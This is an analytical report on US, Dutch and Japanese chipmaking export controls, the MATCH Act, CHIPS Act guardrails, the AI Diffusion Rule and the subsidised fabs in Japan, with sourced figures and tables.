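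The allies had to write national rules because the existing international arrangement did not cover these machines. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some 40 countries on sensitive exports, lithography machines needed a licence if their wavelength was below 193 nanometres or their calculated smallest feature was 45 nanometres or less. The calculation multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides it by the lens's numerical aperture. For an immersion machine, this gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, so the arrangement did not require a licence. Changing the list takes the consent of every member, and Russia, a member, had made clear that it would veto proposals.

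### Japan's 23 categories and the Dutch licences

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry amended its export order in May 2023, and the change took effect on 23 July. The amendment added 23 categories of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. These include immersion machines and tools that only EUV factories need, such as those that coat wafers with EUV photoresist or check EUV patterns for flaws.

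The order does not mention China. Exporters need individual licences to sell to most of the world, but can use simpler general licences for 42 friendly countries and regions. The ministry said the order was meant to prevent military use and was not aimed at any particular country. This wording gave Beijing less reason to treat the order as a hostile act, though China was clearly the customer most affected. It also left the ministry free to approve or refuse each sale to China.

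The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023 and covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or better, starting with ASML's NXT:2000i, along with some deposition equipment. It did not cover ASML's slightly less precise NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In late 2023 Washington claimed control over exports of those two models to advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands extended its own rule to them in September 2024, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences.

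Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of specific machines. American rules also covered ordinary machines bound for advanced factories, so a Japanese company could sell an older etching machine to a Chinese plant that an American competitor could not supply.

### The December 2024 rules

On 2 December 2024, BIS tried to close part of this gap by applying the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. A listed machine made abroad now needed an American licence to go to China if it was made with American technology or contained a chip made with that technology, as almost every modern machine does. A second rule covered a wider range of foreign machines bound for certain factories on the Entity List. BIS also listed 24 more types of equipment and added 140 names to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers.

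BIS then exempted machines exported from Japan, the Netherlands and some 30 other countries, reasoning that these countries had comparable controls or could adopt them. The rules applied to equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. American companies have large plants in Singapore and Malaysia, so the rules also prevented them from supplying China from abroad.

The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory stack, which covered every type then in production. The foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to Samsung and SK Hynix, and this time South Korea received no exemption. BIS did not restrict HBM already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still send it to China inside an H20.

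Chinese chip designers had relied on the Korean companies for HBM, and the memory rule left them with stockpiles and whatever Chinese memory makers could produce. Because of the exemption, Washington still depended on the allies' own rules to restrict machines for the most important chipmaking steps. According to ChinaTalk, the United States made no substantial change to its chip and equipment controls over the next year and a half.

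### What each country still allows

The widest remaining gap is in servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. ChinaTalk reports that American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, including machines they could no longer sell there today.

| Transaction | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
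| Selling the most precise immersion machines to China | Makes none | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Selling unlisted, older machines to an advanced Chinese factory | Presumption of denial | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |
| Servicing machines in an advanced Chinese factory | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

Servicing matters because these machines need constant attention. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, prevent breakdowns and replace worn parts, such as the laser in a DUV machine. ChinaTalk cites some experts who think China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without this help.

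ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. The engineers who service the machines in China are mostly Chinese, hired locally or through subcontractors, and a factory could employ them directly if the foreign companies left. Spare parts would be harder to replace. The lasers come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply substitutes, and unauthorised parts dealers are common in the industry, but nobody knows how well these parts would work in a machine that needs nanometre precision. A ban on servicing would probably reduce output and raise costs, increasingly so as parts wore out, but a complete stop within a year looks like the most extreme possible outcome.

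A ban on servicing could also help Chinese engineers learn how the machines work. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist, Lithos Graphein, who expects that the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to build its own. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Chinese companies can already dismantle a machine they own, but they would lose a working machine and ASML's support. A ban would end that support anyway, and as machines failed, companies could dismantle those instead of working ones.

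### Chinese purchases since the controls

China's purchases rose after the controls began. The table shows ASML's sales there, including servicing.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 29% | €9.5 billion |

ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Some accounts give higher figures for China's share, such as the Hindustan Times' 40% for 2024, because they count only machines and not servicing. The fall in China's share since 2024 exaggerates the decline in ASML's sales there. Those sales fell by about 7% in 2025, while sales everywhere else grew by more than a quarter as demand for AI chips rose.

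China provided about a quarter of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2023 and about 44% in the following year, when Japan's controls came into force. The share reached almost half between April and June 2024 and averaged about 40% for the year to March 2025. Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 Tokyo Electron and America's Applied Materials both still earned a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML did.

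Stockpiling explains much of this. Chinese companies knew that controls were tightening, and each announcement came months before the rule took effect. They could also buy older machines freely, and they used large state subsidies to expand production of older chips. In 2023, ASML also filled earlier Chinese orders that it had lacked the capacity to deliver, while other customers were postponing theirs.

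After these purchases, Chinese factories had at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023, according to an estimate cited by Hindustan Times. On that estimate, more than 170 arrived after both allies' controls had taken effect. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), in which the Dutch technology site IO+ summarizes reporting by the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, puts Chinese spending on DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026.

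Members of Congress saw this as a failure of allied controls. According to a House committee report of October 2025, the toolmakers ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together made $38 billion of sales to China in 2024. AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025) reports the committee's finding that China took 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, up from 26% in 2022. The committee also found that ASML and Tokyo Electron increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies while Washington tightened the rules for American firms.

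These figures are clearer evidence of heavy buying than of backfilling. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so its Chinese sales did not replace American ones, although a factory needs lithography machines to use other companies' etching machines. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials, so its rising share fits the backfilling account better. But the $38 billion includes sales by the three American companies, which also sold large amounts of equipment for older chips. A clear test would compare each type of machine at each restricted factory before and after the controls, which the published totals do not allow.

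### The MATCH Act

Lawmakers responded with the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act. The bill would give allies a deadline to match American controls. If they missed it, the US government would have to impose the controls on their companies. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House version on 2 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

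The bill would ban sales of certain chipmaking machines to all of China, including to older factories. It covers all immersion lithography machines, whatever their overlay, as well as tools for cobalt deposition, very cold ("cryogenic") etching, and making the vertical connections in stacked memory. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* lists ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E among the machines affected.

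The bill would impose a near-total equipment ban on SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, along with their affiliates and China's toolmakers. They could not receive any equipment within American jurisdiction, and the government would refuse licences for servicing what they already had. Servicing includes repair, software updates, remote diagnosis, training and advice.

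Both parts exempt factories in China that foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix already own. The United States can exempt an allied country's exports from its rules if that country adopts equivalent ones.

The bill would cover foreign machines that contain any American content or any chip made with American technology. ASML's machines meet both tests. It would expire after five years, but until then a president could not trade the controls away in a negotiation with Beijing.

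Congress has worked with several versions, and they differ most on the deadline and on servicing.

| Version | Deadline for allies | Possible extension | Servicing at restricted factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, as introduced | 150 days | 90 days | Licence needed, with a policy of denial |
| House committee version | 240 days | 60 days | Licence needed |
| Senate bill | 150 days | 90 days | Licence needed, with a policy of denial |

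The committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), also removed the named ban on cryogenic etching and left Huawei and Hua Hong out of its definition of restricted factories. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would have officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy before acting against an ally's companies.

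### The case for and against the bill

The bill's supporters want to stop China from adding to its stock of immersion machines and to degrade the ones it has. FDD Action, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI ...", according to IO+. Supporters also consider it unfair that American companies have given up servicing work that their allied competitors still do. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, answers the commercial objection by predicting that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

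Opponents see the same outcome as a reason to keep selling. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October 2026 that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That rise began under the present controls, which supports Dassen's claim that restrictions encourage Chinese buyers to switch to local suppliers. But local suppliers gained share while ASML was selling more in China than ever, which suggests that continued sales do not prevent the switch.

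Hindustan Times also objects that the ban would tighten the supply of older chips unrelated to AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new immersion machines. But the same machine can make both older chips and AI chips, so if Washington exempted older factories, it would have to trust or check that a machine stayed in an older factory.

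amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that supports Trump, objects that the bill would weaken the president as a negotiator. If the Dutch offered to stop servicing machines at a few key factories at once in return for licences elsewhere, he could accept only if the result met the standard that Congress had set. The newsletter points to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i as proof that pressure works without a new law, since the Dutch took over control of both machines. But that took most of a year, in which ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China. A deadline would have shortened the wait, though it would also have told Chinese buyers how long they had to place orders.

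### Dutch and Japanese interests

The Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act since the spring. By June 2026 ministers had visited Washington about it twice in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The Dutch called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On a visit to Beijing on 25 November, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed."

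IO+ estimates that ASML's total Chinese sales at risk are up to $9 billion, more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion of annual servicing revenue usually cited. ASML could also face conflicting laws, because China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

Japan has similar interests, although Dutch ministers have led the public opposition. Nikon would lose its remaining Chinese market for immersion machines, and Tokyo Electron depends on China more than ASML does. To satisfy the bill, Japan would have to go beyond its list of 23 categories, control sales and servicing for particular Chinese factories, and accept a greater risk of Chinese retaliation. It would also have to give up its position that its controls don't target any particular country. If it refused, Washington would regulate Tokyo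 Electron and Nikon directly, and Japan's December 2024 exemption would lose most of its value.

### The bill in December 2026

Congress usually passes disputed measures like this by attaching them to the annual defence bill, which has become law every year for more than half a century. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April, but the bill then advanced slowly. In October, American manufacturers' groups asked Senate leaders to reconsider it, and the White House reportedly wanted it limited to equipment for advanced chips. Support grew after a scandal in November that led Jensen Huang to step down as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days and renewed doubts about how well the company controlled its exports.

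On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the final defence package. This was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed little, except that foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. How much this would help ASML and Tokyo Electron depends on how BIS treats their applications. The House committee version already required only a licence for servicing, but according to another part of the text, officials were expected to review those applications under a presumption of denial.

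If the bill became law at the end of December with the Senate's 150 days, allies would have until the end of May 2027. The House committee's 240 days and full extension would give them until late October. Chinese companies could keep ordering unrestricted machines in the meantime, and the bill lists stockpiling as a risk of any extension. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to amuse on X, the Dutch trade minister has said his government will ask Washington not to enforce the act if it passes.

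## How US policy pushed chip investment toward allies

Export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, but they do not determine where other companies build chip factories. The Biden administration tried to influence that through subsidies, investment rules, agreements with allies and, in its last week, a plan to ration AI chips among most of the world's countries. Of these, only the subsidies paid companies to build, and they covered only factories in the United States. Allies such as Japan stood to gain mainly because Washington made China a worse place to invest and accepted that allied governments would subsidise factories in their own countries.

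### The CHIPS Act conditions

Of the $52 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act, $39 billion was for companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States. SSTI's *NIST issues final rules to prevent improper use of CHIPS Act funding* summarises two conditions that recipients accept. The *expansion clawback* restricts a recipient's growth in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The *technology clawback* restricts joint research and technology licensing with certain companies and institutions from those countries. A recipient that breaks either condition may have to repay the whole award.

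The expansion limits last ten years from the date of the award. The Commerce Department set numerical thresholds for them in September 2023, in the Federal Register's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*.

| Recipient's factory in China | Limit for ten years |
|---|---|
| Existing factory for advanced chips | No new cleanroom or other space that raises capacity by more than 5% |
| New factory for advanced chips | Barred |
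| Existing factory for older chips | No new cleanroom space or production line that raises capacity by 10% or more |
| New factory for older chips | Allowed if at least 85% of its output, by value, goes into products used in China |

Older chips are logic chips of 28 nanometres or larger, working memory above 18 nanometres and storage chips with fewer than 128 layers. The memory limits match those in the October 2022 export rule, but the logic limit is stricter. The September text defined expansion as an increase in an existing factory's capacity, which left some doubt about whether new factories counted. Three months later, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*, an amendment from NIST, which runs the programme, confirmed that they do.

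The 5% limit applies to added floor space, so a company can still replace old machines with better ones. The owner of a memory plant that starts 100,000 wafers a month could not build an extension for another 10,000, but it could install newer machines that fit more memory on each wafer. The firms most affected were Samsung, which made roughly 40% of its storage chips in China, and SK Hynix, which made roughly 40% of its working memory there. Samsung's award was $4.7 billion, and SK Hynix's was $458 million.

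Companies can avoid the conditions by not taking the money, but a separate tax credit for chip factories in the United States carries similar limits, and most companies that build there want it. The credit was originally 25% of the investment and is now 35%. According to *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Commerce left more of the terms to negotiation with each funding recipient than it had first proposed, and no longer bound every company under common control with the recipient.

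Export controls can also restrict the same factories, whether or not their owners accept subsidies. In August 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permissions that had let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese plants. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. This policy is stricter on upgrades than the CHIPS Act.

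### Limits on American investment in China

Until 2025 an American fund could legally finance a Chinese company that Nvidia was not allowed to sell to. In August 2023 Biden ordered the Treasury to close this gap, and its rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule bans some investments in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to report others within 30 days of completing them.

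| Chinese company's business | Banned | Must be reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designing chips above the export thresholds; making advanced logic or memory; advanced packaging; making chipmaking machines | Designing, making or packaging other chips |
| AI models | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations; models for military or mass-surveillance use | Models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and some with sensitive uses |

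By 2025, the largest models had reached ten times the limit of 10^25 operations. The limit is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological data. The rule covers purchases of shares in private companies, some loans, joint ventures and new factories. It exempts publicly traded shares, so an American pension fund can still buy shares in Alibaba, which trains large AI models, on the New York Stock Exchange.

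The rule binds American citizens and companies wherever they are, and an American parent must try to stop its foreign subsidiaries from making banned deals. It does not bind a Japanese bank or a fund in Abu Dhabi. China also has its own capital. In May 2024, Beijing set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The Treasury's case for the rule is less about the money than about the other benefits investors bring, such as management advice, contacts, help with hiring and credibility with other investors.

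Much of the American money had left China before the rule existed. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, put American venture investment in China at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022. China's crackdown on its own technology companies and the difficulty of listing them in New York probably explain much of the fall. The rule therefore does more to hinder the money's return than it did to drive it out.

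A later president could have revoked Biden's order, but Congress made the restrictions law in December 2025 by adding the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the list of technologies, and extends the restrictions from China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new rules.

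### Agreements with allies

On 4 May 2022, before either the CHIPS Act or the chip controls, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Japan's economy minister, Koichi Hagiuda, agreed on *Basic Principles on Semiconductor Cooperation*. The two governments would cooperate on the basis of open markets, make supply chains more resilient in both countries and among like-minded partners, and choose projects that complement each other. The areas they listed for joint work were manufacturing capacity, training, research, transparency and emergency planning for shortages. Later that month Biden and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced a joint task force on next-generation chips.

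The principles are non-binding and provide no funding, but they were politically useful. Japan was about to spend heavily on its own chip factories, and a subsidy race among allies was a real possibility. With the principles in place, the Japanese government could present its subsidies as part of a shared plan, and American companies such as IBM could transfer advanced chip technology to a Japanese partner with both governments' support.

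The United States and the European Union similarly agreed to share information about chip subsidies and warn each other of shortages. The CHIPS Act gave the State Department $500 million over five years for projects abroad, compared with $39 billion for factories at home. In December 2025 the Trump administration introduced *Pax Silica*, a declaration on AI supply chains, and Japan was among the first to sign. None of these documents requires a company to build anything.

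### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's most ambitious attempt to steer investment concerned data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. BIS had previously required licences to export advanced AI chips only to China and several dozen other countries. The new rule extended the requirement worldwide, then exempted or limited countries according to which of three groups they belonged to. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the members of each group.

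| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | Licence exception, no national limit |
| Tier 2 | Every country in neither of the other groups, such as India, Singapore, Malaysia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences likely up to a national allocation |
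| Tier 3 | Macau, China, Russia and about 20 others | Presumption of denial |

An ordinary Tier 2 country was allocated 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, officials would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its allocation, then refuse them. LexBlog notes that a government that made security commitments to Washington could get up to double the allocation. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for a single buyer needed no licence and did not count toward the allocation.

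Companies could also apply for validated status, which took their chips out of the national allocation. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that they would have to meet requirements on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. A company from most Tier 2 countries could then install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. Companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could apply for a single approval covering most of the world, but it limited where they put their chips:

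- At least 75% of the company's AI computing power had to stay in Tier 1 countries.
- No more than 7% could be in any one Tier 2 country.
- An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company owned one million H100-equivalents. It would have to keep at least 750,000 in Tier 1, including at least 500,000 at home. It could put up to 250,000 in Tier 2, but at most 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to reach that limit. The remaining 250,000 would have to go to the United States or an ally, and all of them could go to Japan.

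Japan already had access to the chips without a licence, so the rule would have helped it only by restricting its rivals' access. Malaysia and Singapore compete with Japan for Asian data centres, and Malaysia has cheaper land and power. A company that wanted one very large site in Asia would have found it easier to get the chips for Osaka than for Johor. Nobody knows how much investment that would have moved, because Japan's expensive electricity and slow grid connections would still have discouraged investors.

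Raimondo said the policy would "help build a trusted technological ecosystem around the world", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The rationale was that the largest clusters, and the models trained on them, would be in countries whose laws and security Washington trusted, and that capping each country's chips would also cap how many could leak from it to China. Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that they would do nothing for American security. A Tier 2 government that reached its allocation would also have a reason to buy Chinese chips, which worked against the rule's purpose. Tier 1 left out Poland, Portugal and other EU members, although goods move freely within the bloc.

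Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. But the text stayed in the federal code, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether an announcement was enough. Pillsbury reports that the GAO found the planned rescission was not yet a final action it could review, but the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress overturn regulations. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

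The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts rented computing power, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and noted that it "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions this removed: the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions for allies and small orders, the validated status for data centres and a control on the weights of advanced AI models.

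Meanwhile, the United States had made its own deals with countries that the rule would have limited. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A GB300 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so either sale alone would have exceeded the ordinary three-year allocation for a whole country.

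### Did investment leave China, and did it go to allies?

Chip investment can leave China without going to US allies, and allies can gain investment without China losing it, though supporters of steering investment often treat the two as one claim. Investors who pull money out of China can decide not to invest it elsewhere, or can invest it in countries that are not allies. Chinese investors can also more than replace the money that leaves.

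Foreign companies almost stopped starting new chip projects in China. Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks foreign investment, found that China's share of the world's foreign investment in chips fell from 48% in 2018 to 1% in 2022. The American share rose from zero to 37%, but the combined share of India, Singapore and Malaysia rose from 10% to 38%, and the AI Diffusion Rule later put all three in Tier 2. Almost all of this happened before the October 2022 controls and the CHIPS Act could have had much effect. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020 and its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, in late 2021. The trade war that began in 2018, the pandemic and the chip shortage more likely explain the early part of the shift, though some companies may have built in America because they expected subsidies.

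Total investment in Chinese chip factories rose. The figures below, from the industry association SEMI, show sales of chipmaking equipment in billions of dollars, by where the buyer installs it.

| Location | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 28 | 50 |
| Taiwan | 27 | 17 |
| South Korea | 22 | 20 |
| North America | 10 | 14 |
| Japan | 8 | 8 |
| Europe | 6 | 5 |

Between 2022 and 2024, China's share of world spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about a quarter to more than 40%. Among the United States and its allies, only North America bought more in 2024 than in 2022. This choice of years makes the allies look weaker, because Taiwan's spending was near a peak in 2022, Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2024, and a factory buys most of its machines in its last year or so of construction. Several plants that Washington and Tokyo had subsidised were still under construction. Even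 so, by 2024 foreign capital had left China without reducing the amount China invested, and the allies' gains did not yet show in their equipment purchases.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines how export controls affect American firms' business ties. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers appeared on the US government's restricted lists with similar suppliers that had no such customers, before and after each listing. If both groups had followed the same trend before the listing, a gap that opens afterward is probably its effect.

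The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with the listed customers, as intended. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list and formed fewer new relationships in China. *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, attributes this to fear that an unlisted buyer might pass goods on to a restricted one. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, the revised version of the study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, reports that they struggled to find others at home or in politically aligned regions. The first version likewise reported no evidence of *friend-shoring*, the movement of trade to friendly countries.

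Around the announcements, the share prices of affected suppliers fell about 2.5% more than overall market movements would predict. The loss averaged $857 million per company and totaled about $130 billion. The suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people and received less bank lending. Crosignani and colleagues call this "collateral damage" to the firms whose technology the government wants to protect.

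The $130 billion is a loss of market value, not lost revenue. It reflects what investors expected in the days around each listing, and part of it may have come back. A few very large companies can account for much of such a total. The finding on friend-shoring is narrow. The study tracks who buys from American suppliers in many industries after the government lists particular customers. It does not track where chip companies build factories, and it does not isolate the October 2022 rules, which restrict products. If US policy led TSMC to open a factory in Japan, these data might not show it. The study does undermine the idea that cutting off Chinese customers is enough by itself to make American sellers move that business to allies.

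### Tariffs and investment pledges under Trump

In March 2025, Trump told Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act. He argued that tariffs would bring factories to the United States without subsidies, because foreign companies could avoid the tariffs by building there. The day before, TSMC had raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $165 billion. His administration kept most of the existing awards but changed some of the terms. In August 2025, it converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares, which gave the government about 10% of the company. Intel still cannot use the money to expand in certain countries.

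Japan's agreement came in July 2025. Trump had threatened a general tariff of 25% on Japanese goods and was already charging 27.5% on Japanese cars. He lowered both to 15%, and Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in chips, energy, shipbuilding, critical minerals, medicines and AI. A memorandum that the two governments signed on 4 September 2025 sets out the process:

1. A committee under the American commerce secretary recommends projects, after consulting Japan.
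2. The president chooses among them, up to 19 January 2029, the day before his term ends.
3. Japan has 45 business days to provide the money. If it declines, the United States may raise tariffs again.
4. The two countries split a project's cash flow equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest. After that the United States takes 90%.

Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a factory that pays out $1.2 billion a year. Japan would receive $600 million a year until it recovered its money, which would take almost 17 years even without interest, and $120 million a year after that. A private investor would be unlikely to accept these terms, so most of the money is to come as loans and guarantees from two Japanese state institutions. Japan's negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, said that direct investment in shares would be only 1% to 2% of the total. On that estimate, $5.5 billion to $11 billion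 of the $550 billion would resemble ordinary investment.

Taiwan's January 2026 agreement is more specific about chips than Japan's. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion, and their government promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, a company building a chip factory in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of the chip tariffs Trump had threatened. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. Japan received only a promise that its chips would not face a higher tariff than any other partner's.

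Both administrations drew allied companies' factories to the United States, but Biden did so with American subsidies and left allies free to subsidise their own. Trump uses allied money for projects he selects, so funds that a Japanese state bank lends for a plant in Ohio are not available for one in Hokkaido. Supporters of this approach can point out that Japan's $550 billion pledge is more than ten times the CHIPS Act's budget and costs American taxpayers little directly, although importers pay the tariffs and pass on some of the cost.

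The tariff threat behind the pledges has also weakened. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for his general tariffs did not authorise them. The tariff on cars, Japan's largest export to the United States, rests on a different law and survived, and Tokyo did not withdraw its promise. Three days before the ruling, Trump had announced the first three projects, worth about $36 billion: a gas power station in Ohio, an oil export terminal in Texas and a plant in Georgia that will make synthetic diamond for industrial uses, including chipmaking. The diamond plant, the only one of the three in the chip supply chain, accounts for about $600 million, less than 2% of the total.

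## What Japan gained and what it paid

Japan appears to have gained the most from the American effort to move chip production toward allies. Since 2022, TSMC has opened a factory in Kumamoto and started building another next to it. The American memory maker Micron has expanded its plant in Hiroshima, and a new Japanese company, Rapidus, has built a factory in Hokkaido to make the most advanced chips. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) spent heavily on all of these factories, though only some of them make, or will make, anything that goes into an AI chip.

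| Factory | Owner | Product | Japanese state money | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto 1 | TSMC, with Sony, Denso and Toyota | Older logic chips for cars, image sensors and industry | Up to ¥476 billion | Since December 2024 |
| Kumamoto 2 | The same | 3-nanometre logic, suitable for AI chips | ¥732 billion under the original plan | Planned for December 2028 |
| Hiroshima | Micron | Working memory (DRAM), the raw material of HBM | Up to ¥713 billion | Since 2023; expansion due in 2028 |
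| Rapidus | Japanese companies and the state | 2-nanometre logic, first for cars and robots, later for AI | ¥2.6 trillion so far | Planned for October 2027 to March 2028 |

Most of the figures for Kumamoto and Hiroshima come from METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025), an overview of chip policy. At the 2026 exchange rate of about ¥160 to the dollar, ¥1 trillion was worth a little over $6 billion.

### TSMC in Kumamoto

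TSMC owns about 86.5% of JASM, the company that runs the Kumamoto factories. Sony, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso, all likely customers, hold the rest. METI based its subsidy for the first factory on a plan for 55,000 wafers a month, some at 12 to 16 nanometres and the rest at 22 to 28. In October 2026 it approved a smaller plan of 45,000 wafers a month, all at 22 to 28 nanometres, according to *熊本二廠 台積3奈米製程獲准* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Chips of this kind control cars and factory equipment and process signals from image sensors, but do not train AI models. A shortage of them halted Japanese car production lines in 2021.

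Plans for the second factory have changed more. TSMC first planned to make 48,000 wafers a month at 6 and 12 nanometres, with shipments from late 2027. In February 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, that the factory would make 3-nanometre chips instead. Tseng reports in Focus Taiwan that he cited AI demand. The plan METI approved on 16 October calls for only 6,000 wafers a month, starting in December 2028. Even if a 3-nanometre wafer sold for twice the price of the wafers in the first plan, monthly revenue would be a quarter of that under the first plan.

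TSMC may expand later. Taiwan's government, whose permission the company also needed, has cleared 15,000 wafers a month. But TSMC will build in phases as demand grows and on the premise of Japanese government support, according to The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*. METI has asked for the money in its budget for fiscal 2027. (Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March.)

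The first phase could still matter for AI. If every wafer were used for large AI processors and yielded 25 working ones, 6,000 wafers a month would produce 1.8 million processors a year. But TSMC has not said who will get the wafers, and phone makers also buy 3-nanometre chips. AI processors made in Kumamoto would need advanced packaging, which TSMC does mainly in Taiwan.

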